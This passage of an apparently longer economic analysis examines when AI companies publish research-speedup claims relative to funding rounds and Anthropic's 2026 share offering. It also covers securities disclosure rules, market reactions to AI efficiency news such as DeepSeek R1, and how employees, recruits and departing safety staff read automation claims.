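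## When claims are made: funding rounds and share offerings

If executives quote a figure because investors like it, we would expect them to quote it most often when their company is about to sell shares. The models in earlier sections treat a company's need for money as fixed, but it rises and falls, and outsiders often know roughly when it will peak.

### What a sale date predicts

In the entry game, an owner who sold more of the company cared more about its current price. A high price matters most just before a sale, because it lets the owners raise the same money by selling less of the company.

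In an invented example, a company will sell shares in month 6, and claiming a speedup before then adds 10 to its gain from the sale. Rivals will work out the company's progress for themselves by month 12, and the company loses 1 for each month sooner that they learn of it.

| Month of the claim | Gain from the sale | Cost from rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
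| 6, just before the sale | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 7, just after the sale | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The company gains most by publishing just before the sale. If a rule forced it to stay quiet from month 3 onward, it would publish at the last moment allowed and gain only 1. By the same reasoning, a company should favor high figures and confident language before a sale and leave doubts and disappointing results until afterwards. Investors can anticipate this, so they should discount any claim made shortly before a sale that they can't check.

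The incentive to make a speedup claim before a share offering may be weaker than the amount raised suggests. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so investors bought only about 5.4% of it. A claim that raised the share price by 10% would have gained the existing owners about 0.54% of the company's value. They would have lost that gain if rivals' and regulators' responses to the claim had cut the company's long-run value by about 0.6%.

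Anthropic wasn't short of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, though it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. But staff had their own reasons to care about the share price. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and because they still held the rest, the price mattered to them after the offering too.

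A company also can't be sure when its sale will happen. On 6 September, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of Anthropic listing by the end of October at 88.5%, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), but the company listed on 19 November. PitchBook (2026) had warned that questions from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could add 60 to 90 days.

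### Money and claims since March 2025

| Date | Funding or corporate event | Speedup claim or goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Anthropic raises $3.5 billion | |
| 10 March 2025 | | Amodei forecasts that AI will write 90% of code in three to six months |
| 2 September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion | |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring | OpenAI aims for an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028 |
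| January 2026 | Anthropic is negotiating a new round | Head of Claude Code says AI writes "pretty much 100%" of the company's code |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion | |
| 13 February 2026 | | Amodei puts the total speedup from coding models at 15–20% |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI announces $110 billion of new investment | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic reports the 4x survey result |
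| May 2026 | A private round values Anthropic at $965 billion | |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft prospectus | |
| 3 June 2026 | | Anthropic's essay gives 80% of code, 8 times the volume and 4 times the output |
| 14 August 2026 | | Anthropic's Risk Report says "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI announces its research intern and 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
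| 17 September 2026 | | Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files publicly | Over 90% of code, and over 45 times the 2024 volume per engineer |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic amends its filing | It "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic amends its filing again and starts its roadshow | It has met the threshold |
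| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares start trading | |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* dates the June essay to a Wednesday, which would be two days after Anthropic submitted its draft.

Anthropic's figure for code per engineer rose from 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter to more than 45 times in the third. Some of this may be real growth, but the measure seems to have changed too. The essay described the typical engineer, while the filing for the share offering, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), gives an average, which is more flattering. If 90 engineers produce 10 times as much code as before and another 10, each running many agents, produce 360 times as much, the average is 45 times but the typical engineer still produces 10 times as much.

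### How much overlap chance would produce

If we define a funding window as the 90 days up to the announcement of a round or the first day of trading, such windows cover about 58% of the days from 1 March 2025 to 19 November 2026. Six of the table's ten claims from Anthropic fall inside one, compared with 5.8 expected by chance.

Amodei's February estimate missed a window by one day. Counting it would make seven, which sounds like a pattern. But if windows cover 60% of days and claims fall at random, the chance that at least seven of ten land inside is

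10!/(7!3!) × 0.6⁷ × 0.4³ + 10!/(8!2!) × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

At least nine of the ten claims would have to fall inside the windows for the result to be surprising, since that would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. If the windows instead included the whole period after the June draft, they would cover about 71% of days and contain eight of the claims. Eight or more would fall inside them by chance about 40% of the time.

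Three of the ten claims also appeared in the public filing or its amendments, so the offering determined their dates. Three of the other seven fall inside a 90-day window, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

None of this rules out an effect. Suppose Anthropic did time its claims, so that 80% of them fell inside windows covering 60% of days. Nine or more of ten claims would then fall inside only 38% of the time. With forty claims, 30 or more inside would be surprising without timing, and a company that timed its claims this way would reach 30 about 84% of the time. The ten claims here are also the prominent ones, and journalists may notice more claims when an offering is near.

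OpenAI has made fewer dated claims. It announced its research goals on the day it completed its restructuring. SoftBank, a large investor, had made part of its investment depend on the restructuring, so the announcement fits the timing model well. But the goals then set the date of the next claim, since OpenAI had promised an intern by September 2026 and announced one that month. It published *Research acceleration* in November, although Parekh (2026) had written in *AI* in late October that OpenAI's share offering was now expected in 2027.

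The tone of the claims only partly fits the model. Amodei made the boldest forecast a week after Anthropic raised money, when the model predicts less enthusiasm. The modest estimate of 15–20% fits, since it came the day after a round. In August, with an offering pending, Anthropic publicly said "not yet by a factor of 2" while its private estimate was just under 2, so it passed up a chance to impress investors. By November the tone was closer to what the model predicts. Inquisitr quotes Amodei in the roadshow video saying that AI could bring "an age of miracles", though he also spoke of managing the risks. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger quite a lot.

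### Other reasons for the same dates

Model launches explain when some claims are made. Anthropic reported the 4x survey result in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which had to come out with the model. A launch can also help a company raise money, so launches and fundraising are not fully separate explanations.

Policy debates explain the timing of other claims. In its June essay, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development that countries could verify. Its September measures followed a weekend in which several AI leaders called for a slowdown. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes that Anthropic encouraged competitors to publish similar figures.

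A company finds it easiest to raise money when its research is going well, which is also when it has more to report. Claims and funding rounds would therefore cluster even if executives never thought about timing.

On November 10, Anthropic opened its roadshow and said it had met the threshold. The timing has several possible explanations, because METR had published its assessment on the 5th and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated the 9th. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company promoting its speed would probably have issued one. Anthropic may have thought that investors had to know before they bought.

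Some statements came at a bad time for fundraising. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and Evan Hubinger put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called this "a doozy of a risk factor" for the offering. Anthropic had no say in when Coxon resigned, but Amodei chose to call for a slowdown days later, six weeks before the public filing. If investors took his call as a sign of lower future growth, it hurt the offering. As with the warnings discussed earlier, they may instead have taken it as a sign of how powerful the technology was.

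### What a company may say before it sells shares

US law also affects when companies make these claims. The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering shares before it files publicly, and "offering" can include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. Filing a confidential draft doesn't lift the ban. A company that breaks it may have to delay the sale or buy shares back.

People call the resulting caution the quiet period, but *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a Financial Samurai blog post by an Anthropic investor, points out that it is several periods.

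| Stage | Anthropic's dates | Public statements | Meetings with large investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until 26 October | A bare notice of the offering, and ordinary business news | Allowed, to test interest |
| Between filing and sale | 26 October to 18 November | The prospectus, short notices, and other written offers that meet SEC rules | Allowed, including the roadshow |
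| After the sale | Until mid-December | Ordinary news, usually with care, because dealers must still supply the prospectus | Allowed |

Rule 135 lets a company publish a bare notice of an offering, giving its name, the type and amount of securities, the rough timing and a brief statement of purpose, but not the names of the banks selling the shares. Anthropic (2026) published such a notice on 1 June. Its two short paragraphs give no price or number of shares and don't mention research.

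After the public filing, another rule lets companies disclose a little more. Anthropic's (2026) roadshow announcement gave the number of shares and a price range of $70 to $78, but it too contained nothing about the speed of research.

Testing the waters means asking large institutions privately whether they might buy shares. Congress allowed this in 2012 for smaller "emerging growth companies", and the SEC extended it to all companies in 2019. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the box for emerging growth companies blank, so it would have needed the 2019 rule. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, described meetings in San Francisco where Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, took questions from possible investors before the prospectus was public. Gizmodo doesn't name a rule, but testing the waters would cover such meetings if only large institutions attended. A company could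 discuss its AI speedup there without telling rivals, as long as nothing it said conflicted with the prospectus.

Rule 169, one of two other rules that leave room for research posts, lets a private company keep releasing the kind of factual business information it regularly publishes for customers and others who aren't reading as investors. The rule doesn't cover forecasts such as Amodei's 90% prediction, but the share of code AI wrote last month could qualify. That gives a company preparing an offering another reason to report code counts.

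Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them spreading during those last 30 days. Anthropic published its June essay 145 days before it filed and its September measures 39 days before, so both met the time limit, the second by nine days. Whether Anthropic's lawyers relied on this rule isn't public. An essay that stays on the company's website may not meet the condition about spreading.

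Anthropic also plans to publish its September measures regularly, Reuters reported. A regular series would be easier to defend as ordinary business information and would leave the company less freedom to choose when each figure appears.

Once the filing is public, a company is safest making new claims in the filing itself. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google sold its first shares, and Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus. These rules should therefore lead companies to publish research posts more than a month before a filing, then put new figures in the filing. Anthropic's claims from June to November fit this pattern, but the rules would have produced it whether or not the company wanted to promote its shares.

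A private funding round has no public prospectus. The company generally can't advertise the round publicly, but it has more freedom to talk about its research during negotiations than it would during a public share offering.

### Evidence from earlier share offerings

Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm studied 41 listed companies in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000). About six months before selling new shares, the companies began to disclose much more, especially in the categories where they had the most discretion. The increase was largest when existing shareholders were also selling. Forecasts didn't become more frequent, which fits with the fact that the law discourages them before an offering.

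Lang and Lundholm also found that share prices rose before the offering both at companies that had sharply increased their disclosure and at those that had kept it steady. When the companies announced the sale, the first group's shares fell much further, and they continued to do badly afterwards. This suggests that part of the extra disclosure was hype and that investors only partly saw through it.

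Favorable accounting before a first share offering has similarly been followed by lower returns. In *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1998), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T. J. Wong ranked companies by how aggressively they had used accounting choices to raise reported profits. Over the next three years, the most aggressive quarter of companies returned about 20% less than the most conservative quarter.

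More disclosure before a share sale can also help investors. Nemit Shroff and colleagues found in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (2013) that after the SEC relaxed its limits on communication in 2005, companies disclosed more before selling shares. The extra disclosure was associated with a smaller information gap between companies and investors and a lower cost of raising money.

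The study closest to the AI companies' problem of revealing plans to rivals is *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (2015), by Michael Dambra, Laura Casares Field and Matthew Gustafson. It estimates that a 2012 US law led to 21 more initial public offerings a year, an increase of 25%. The law let smaller companies file draft offering documents confidentially and gauge investors' interest before committing to an offering. The increase was greatest among companies with the most to lose from revealing their plans to rivals, such as drug developers.

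These studies cover companies with audited accounts or standard kinds of news. A speedup claim is harder to check than either, which should leave more room for hype. But in Lang and Lundholm's study, disclosure increased most when existing shareholders were selling, and existing shareholders were offering only about 3% of the shares in Anthropic's planned sale.

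## Why markets read AI efficiency news in opposite ways

Investors own different parts of the AI industry, although the models described so far treat them as one audience that likes good news about research. A laboratory's shareholders gain if its work gets cheaper, but a chipmaker's shareholders gain only if the laboratory keeps buying chips. The best-known market reaction to news of AI efficiency was a steep fall in share prices.

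### The DeepSeek selloff

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 was also far cheaper to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, the word fragments a model writes, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

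Investors also heard that DeepSeek had trained a frontier model for under $6 million. The exact figure was $5.576 million, and it covered only the main training of V3, the base model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure left out salaries, earlier research, test runs and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which a later paper put at about $294,000 of computing. Even so, it was far below outside estimates of the computing costs for GPT-4 ($79 million) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra ($192 million). DeepSeek's costs were mostly self-reported, and some analysts doubted them.

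DeepSeek had published the V3 figure on 27 December, but share prices did not fall until Monday 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store, and *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) treats that day as the peak of public attention. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost $589 billion in value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Nusca (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek* that no company had ever lost more in a day on the US market.

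| Company | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Constellation Energy, which sells power for data centers | −20.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in AI | −8.3% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

The figures for Constellation and SoftBank come from a newswire story in the Milwaukee Independent, and the rest from Taboga. Meta may have risen because it earns its money from advertising, so cheaper AI mainly lowers its costs.

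The next day, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that Wall Street thought the reaction was overdone. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% that day but were still almost 10% below their price before the selloff. They fell again in the spring over US tariffs and passed their pre-selloff price in June.

Event studies compare a share's return around some news with the return expected from its usual relationship to the market. Zhao (2025) used this method in a preliminary paper, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, to study US companies between 21 and 28 January. Companies that had mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 did 1.2% better than those that hadn't. The gain was larger for companies short of money and for those with secrets to protect, which fits the advantages of a cheap model that a company can run on its own machines. AI developers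 and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao studied separately, lost 4.6%.

The gains lasted at least a month. Zhao estimates them at about $200 billion across 733 companies, roughly a third of what Nvidia alone lost in a day. But that estimate leaves out many who benefit from cheaper AI, such as private companies and consumers, because they have no publicly traded shares.

New models don't usually hurt AI shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading developers, including DeepSeek. The shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by about 1.1% over the three days around a release. DeepSeek's R1 was different because investors took it as news about how many chips the industry would need.

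### Cheaper computing and total spending

Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. When the price falls by 1%, they buy about *e*% more. Suppose a dollar comes to buy *g* times as much effective computing. The price of each unit falls to 1/*g* of what it was, and if *e* stays constant, customers buy *g*^*e* times as much. Spending is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of

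*g*^*e* / *g* = *g*^(*e* − 1)

With *g* = 10, the results are:

| Elasticity *e* | Effective computing used | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | A tenth |
| 0.7 | 5 times | Half |
| 1 | 10 times | The same |
| 1.3 | 20 times | Double |

If the gain comes from better software, chip prices stay the same, so the number of chips sold rises and falls with spending. An investor who hears that AI has become "ten times cheaper" and expects chip sales to fall by 90% is assuming that nobody will use more AI at the lower price.

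William Stanley Jevons made the opposite argument about coal in 1865. As steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal, because cheaper power led people to use many more of them. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, point out that this happens only when demand is elastic (*e* above 1). When *e* is below 1, extra use cancels only part of the saving. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the argument to DeepSeek, saying that cheaper tokens made AI worth using for jobs such as bulk document processing and real-time translation.

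The available estimates of *e* fall on both sides of 1. Hull and Sattath cite 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, and more recent estimates of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5 for rented computing. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found short-run elasticities just above 1 for language models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), and concluded that there was limited scope for Jevons' effect. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives 1.42, but from a simulation. A tenfold efficiency gain could cut spending by two thirds if *e* is 0.5, or raise it by 58% if *e* is 1.2.

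These estimates could be wrong in either direction. When one kind of rented machine gets cheaper, some customers switch to it from another kind, which makes total demand look more elastic than it is. Short-run estimates understate how elastic demand is, because companies need time to build products around cheaper AI.

Spending has risen since R1. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, though some of that increase reflects the marketplace's own growth.

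Anyone who sold Nvidia expecting its sales to shrink was wrong. Taboga goes further and calls the sales growth Jevons' paradox in practice, but the figures can't establish that. The paradox requires spending to be higher than it would have been without the efficiency gain, and demand was also growing because models had improved. Even if *e* were 0.7 and a tenfold efficiency gain had halved spending, a 3.7-fold rise in demand for other reasons would have produced the same growth in Nvidia's revenue.

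### Who keeps the profit

Total demand can grow while model developers earn less. In an invented example, developers spend 100 on computing and charge customers 50% more than that. Computing then becomes twice as effective. In some cases, a free rival model also forces developers to cut their markup to 20%.

| | Spending on computing | Developers' profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 |
| *e* = 1.3, markup stays at 50% | 123 | 62 |
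| *e* = 1.3, markup falls to 20% | 165 | 33 |
| *e* = 0.7, markup stays at 50% | 81 | 41 |
| *e* = 0.7, markup falls to 20% | 95 | 19 |

The lower markup helps chipmakers because it cuts the customer's price further and people buy more. With *e* at 1.3, spending on chips rises by 65% while developers' profit falls by a third, so a chip investor and a laboratory investor could agree on every number in the table and still trade in opposite directions.

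Taboga similarly argues that downloadable models shift profits around the industry without eliminating them. OpenRouter's figures show a similar pattern. Use of closed models from four leading US laboratories grew nearly fortyfold in eighteen months, but their share of total use fell from 64% to 23%.

A second Chinese release helps to separate the two effects. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best closed models but wasn't especially cheap. A standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on it, less than on the closest US models but 3.8 times as much as on Grok 4.5. Investors learned from the release that there was one more strong competitor, but learned little about how many chips AI needs.

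| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI laboratory | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI laboratory | Not listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia's fall in July is hard to attribute to Kimi K3. Semafor's *Markets sink on global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) linked that week's losses to doubts about whether AI spending could last, which persisted despite record earnings from the chipmaker TSMC. The gap between the Chinese companies is better evidence of Kimi K3's effect, because those doubts affected all of them. Zhipu and MiniMax mostly sell models that compete with Kimi K3, while Alibaba has a large business outside AI.

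An efficiency gain that a company keeps to itself is easier for markets to interpret. Alphabet's shares rose on 20 July after reports that it was developing a more efficient AI chip, according to International Business Times' *Alphabet Is Reportedly Developing a More Efficient AI Chip* (2026).

### From cheaper computing to faster research

A speedup claim is about the pace of research, but faster research also makes computing more effective sooner. In Anthropic's example from earlier, doubling the rate of progress meant making algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times. If we treat each gain as a price cut, a year of research has the following effect on spending:

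| Elasticity *e* | Algorithms 3 times as efficient | Algorithms 27 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls by 28% | Falls by 63% |
| 1.3 | Rises by 39% | Rises by 169% |

At the old pace, an investor who believes *e* is 1.3 expects about twice as much spending as one who believes it is 0.7. At the new pace, the first investor expects about seven times as much as the second. A credible speedup claim can therefore widen disagreement about chipmakers, even among people who accept the claimed speedup.

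The calculation probably understates demand, because better algorithms also let models do things that customers couldn't buy before. AI agents that do research also need computing power, so a lab may order more chips long before its discoveries make anything cheaper. But a high figure can strengthen calls to slow AI down. In September 2026, Moneycontrol Hindi's *चिप स्टॉक्स क्रैश होंगे?* described fears that chip shares would suffer because Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported a slowdown.

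Faster research should make the laboratory that achieves it more valuable, but it shortens the life of existing models. Suppose a model costs 30 to train and earns 4 a month until a better one replaces it. The model makes a profit of 18 if that takes a year, but loses 6 if it takes six months.

If only one AI lab speeds up, it can accept that each model earns income for less time, because its own next model takes over that income and may also win customers from rivals. If every lab speeds up, they could all lose money on each model unless training gets cheaper or better models earn more. Investors therefore need to know whether rivals have the same speedup or could soon copy it.

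### Efficiency and financing scares in 2026

The clearest efficiency scare of 2026 concerned memory chips. On 24 March, Google published TurboQuant, an algorithm that greatly reduces the working memory a model needs while it runs. Quartz reported that Samsung's shares fell by nearly 5% that week, and those of SK Hynix and Kioxia by about 6%. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Edge Singapore said the method used a sixth of the memory and was good for the companies that run large models. If every task needed a sixth of the memory, AI use would have to grow sixfold to keep memory sales level. Some analysts replied with Jevons' argument that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it. The shares may also have been vulnerable to a fall, because Kioxia's had risen about 700% since the previous August.

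Chip shares also fell in April, because of doubts about whether OpenAI could pay for the computing it planned to buy, not because of any change in how much computing AI needs. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was missing revenue targets. OpenAI called the report ridiculous. ShareCompare (2026) lists falls that day of 7.7% at Oracle, 4.6% at CoreWeave and 2% at Nvidia. The losses were largest at Oracle and CoreWeave because both depend on renting computing to OpenAI.

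Both worries were present when chip shares fell at the start of July. OpenAI's engineers said they had found a way to halve the cost of running its models (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*), and Meta was reportedly planning to sell its spare computing capacity. The main index of US chip shares fell 6.3% on 1 July and 5.4% the next day. InfoQuest, a Thai news agency, linked falls in Asian chip shares to both stories. *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* (Axios, 2026) mentioned Meta but suggested the drop might simply be the kind that follows a long rise.

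Some July share sales had nothing to do with anyone's view of AI. Van Doorn (2026) reported in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* that the index fell 18.2% that month after doubling in six months. According to Fortune (2026), the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls after its bets lost value.

Investors moved money from chips into business software during the July fall, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*. This fits the idea that cheaper computing helps the companies that build on it, but more capable AI can also threaten software and service companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied how news about AI agents early in the year affected companies that service old computer systems. Around one event in February, trading was about twice its normal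 level both in these companies' shares and in a comparison group of software and infrastructure companies. Only some of the shares fell sharply, which suggests that investors were distinguishing between businesses rather than selling everything connected with the news.

### What a price reaction can reveal

A share price reflects both how likely investors think an outcome is and how much it would matter. Nvidia's 17% fall could mean investors were sure its future profits would be a sixth lower, or that they saw a one-in-three chance of profits halving. It could also mean some investors panicked while others waited to buy.

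A lack of reaction is just as ambiguous. Investors may have disbelieved a claim, already expected it, or not noticed it, as with DeepSeek's cost figure in December 2024. They may also have believed it but thought its good and bad effects cancelled out.

Comparing several companies reveals more. If no other news arrived on the same day, a high speedup claim should produce different patterns depending on what investors concluded:

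| What investors conclude | Publishing laboratory | Rival laboratories | Chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this laboratory is faster, and demand is elastic | Up | Down | Up |
| Only this laboratory is faster, and demand is inelastic | Up | Down | Down |
| Every laboratory is faster, and demand is elastic | Either | Either | Up |
| Every laboratory is faster, and demand is inelastic | Either | Either | Down |
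| The claim contains nothing new | No change | No change | No change |

A fall in chip shares after a speedup claim could mean that investors believed the claim. Chip shares alone can't show whether investors thought the speedup belonged to one company or to all AI companies.

Until recently, there was almost no evidence of the most useful kind, which is how a laboratory's own shareholders react to its speedup claims, because the laboratories that made most of the claims weren't publicly listed. Taboga had to use futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges to include Anthropic and OpenAI in the Kimi K3 comparison, and warns that thin trading may make them unreliable. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, so its next Risk Report may be one of the first chances to see how its shareholders react to a new statement about its speedup.

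## Employees and recruits as readers of automation claims

Many of Anthropic's new shareholders also work there. They gain if a speedup claim raises the share price, but they can infer from the claim how much of their own work Claude may soon do. Recruits can make the same inference about the job they are offered.

In a hypothetical example, a high AI speedup figure raises the expected value of a company's shares by 20% and cuts the time a recruit expects to keep the job from six years to four. The recruit gains financially only if the share grant is worth more than ten years' pay. A senior researcher offered $1 million a year and $20 million in shares gains $2 million. A junior engineer offered $200,000 a year and $400,000 in shares loses $320,000, though the loss is smaller if other employers are still hiring. Someone who thinks the technology is dangerous may not base the decision on money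 at all.

### Senior researchers

Pay offers for well-known researchers were extraordinarily high in 2025. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few leaders could get such sums, and that these weren't simple signing bonuses. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers that summer. Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't match individual offers because that would be unfair to other employees.

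Meta made these offers before Anthropic and OpenAI published their main speedup claims, so the claims can't explain them. But automation could push such pay even higher. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. If a small team directs $2 billion of computing a year and a better leader makes its experiments 5% more useful, that leader is worth $100 million a year. The leader's judgment matters even more if AI lets the same team run more experiments. This advantage may not last, since Anthropic also suggests that AI could learn research taste, as it has learned other skills it once lacked.

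Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company depends on both its people and its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the listed risks include damage to Amodei's reputation. Anthropic also tells investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research." Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. A senior recruit would therefore be joining a company that badly needs senior researchers now but plans to depend on them less.

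One section of Mowshowitz's commentary is headed "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People." OpenAI's staff used almost the same slogan in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned to OpenAI within days.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in May 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. These figures predate the main claims, so they can serve as a baseline but don't measure how staff reacted to anything published in 2026.

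### Junior engineers

New engineers usually learn on tasks that someone else has specified, such as Anthropic's example of fixing a broken export button. With experience, they investigate why a network is slow, and eventually they decide what the team should build next. Claude is best at the well-specified tasks that junior engineers used to do to earn more open-ended work.

Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, but that doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer of them. If a company goes from hiring 30 juniors among 100 people to hiring 60 among 300, the junior share falls from 30% to 20% while the number of juniors hired doubles.

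Employees and recruits can't tell from hiring plans whether an automation claim is true, because a company can need more people even when each one does more. If output per person doubles but the company wants four times the output, it needs twice the staff. Sam Altman said in January 2026 that OpenAI would slow its hiring growth dramatically because it could do much more with fewer people. In March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic expects that a 100-person company will increasingly be able to do the work of a 1,000-person one, but a recruit can't infer from that whether a given company will stay at 100 people.

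In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, but spared the new group for which it had made its largest offers to recruits. It said it wanted smaller teams that could decide faster, and didn't attribute the cuts to automation.

### Better tools and lost purpose

Engineers who keep their jobs may still find them less satisfying. One Anthropic employee quoted in the June essay hadn't written any code for about five months and called the change "a crazy adventure." Another felt, on days when everything worked, that "nothing I do matters." A third missed the small favors that colleagues used to ask of each other. This employee said that Claude is faster and creates no debt, but that each request sent to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration."

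Anthropic selected these quotations, so they can't show how common such feelings are. For an earlier study, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53, and found similarly mixed feelings. Many enjoyed taking on work outside their specialty. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, and some senior staff noticed that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions.

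### Safety staff and the departures of autumn 2026

If a high speedup figure means that capabilities will improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for any given level of capability, and they will get less done in that time unless AI speeds up their own work as much. Some may conclude that they are needed more, and others that they should leave.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thinks even holding progress to its present pace could be a win.

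Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." According to The State of AI, a news site, he had joined Anthropic that same year because of its reputation for safety. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake, and that he objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

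Evan Hubinger, who had managed Benton at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

David Robinson left OpenAI in early October. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures," which get bigger as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson also mentioned that, after three and a half years,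 he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. That partly reflects the company's fast growth, so it isn't evidence that people leave unusually quickly.

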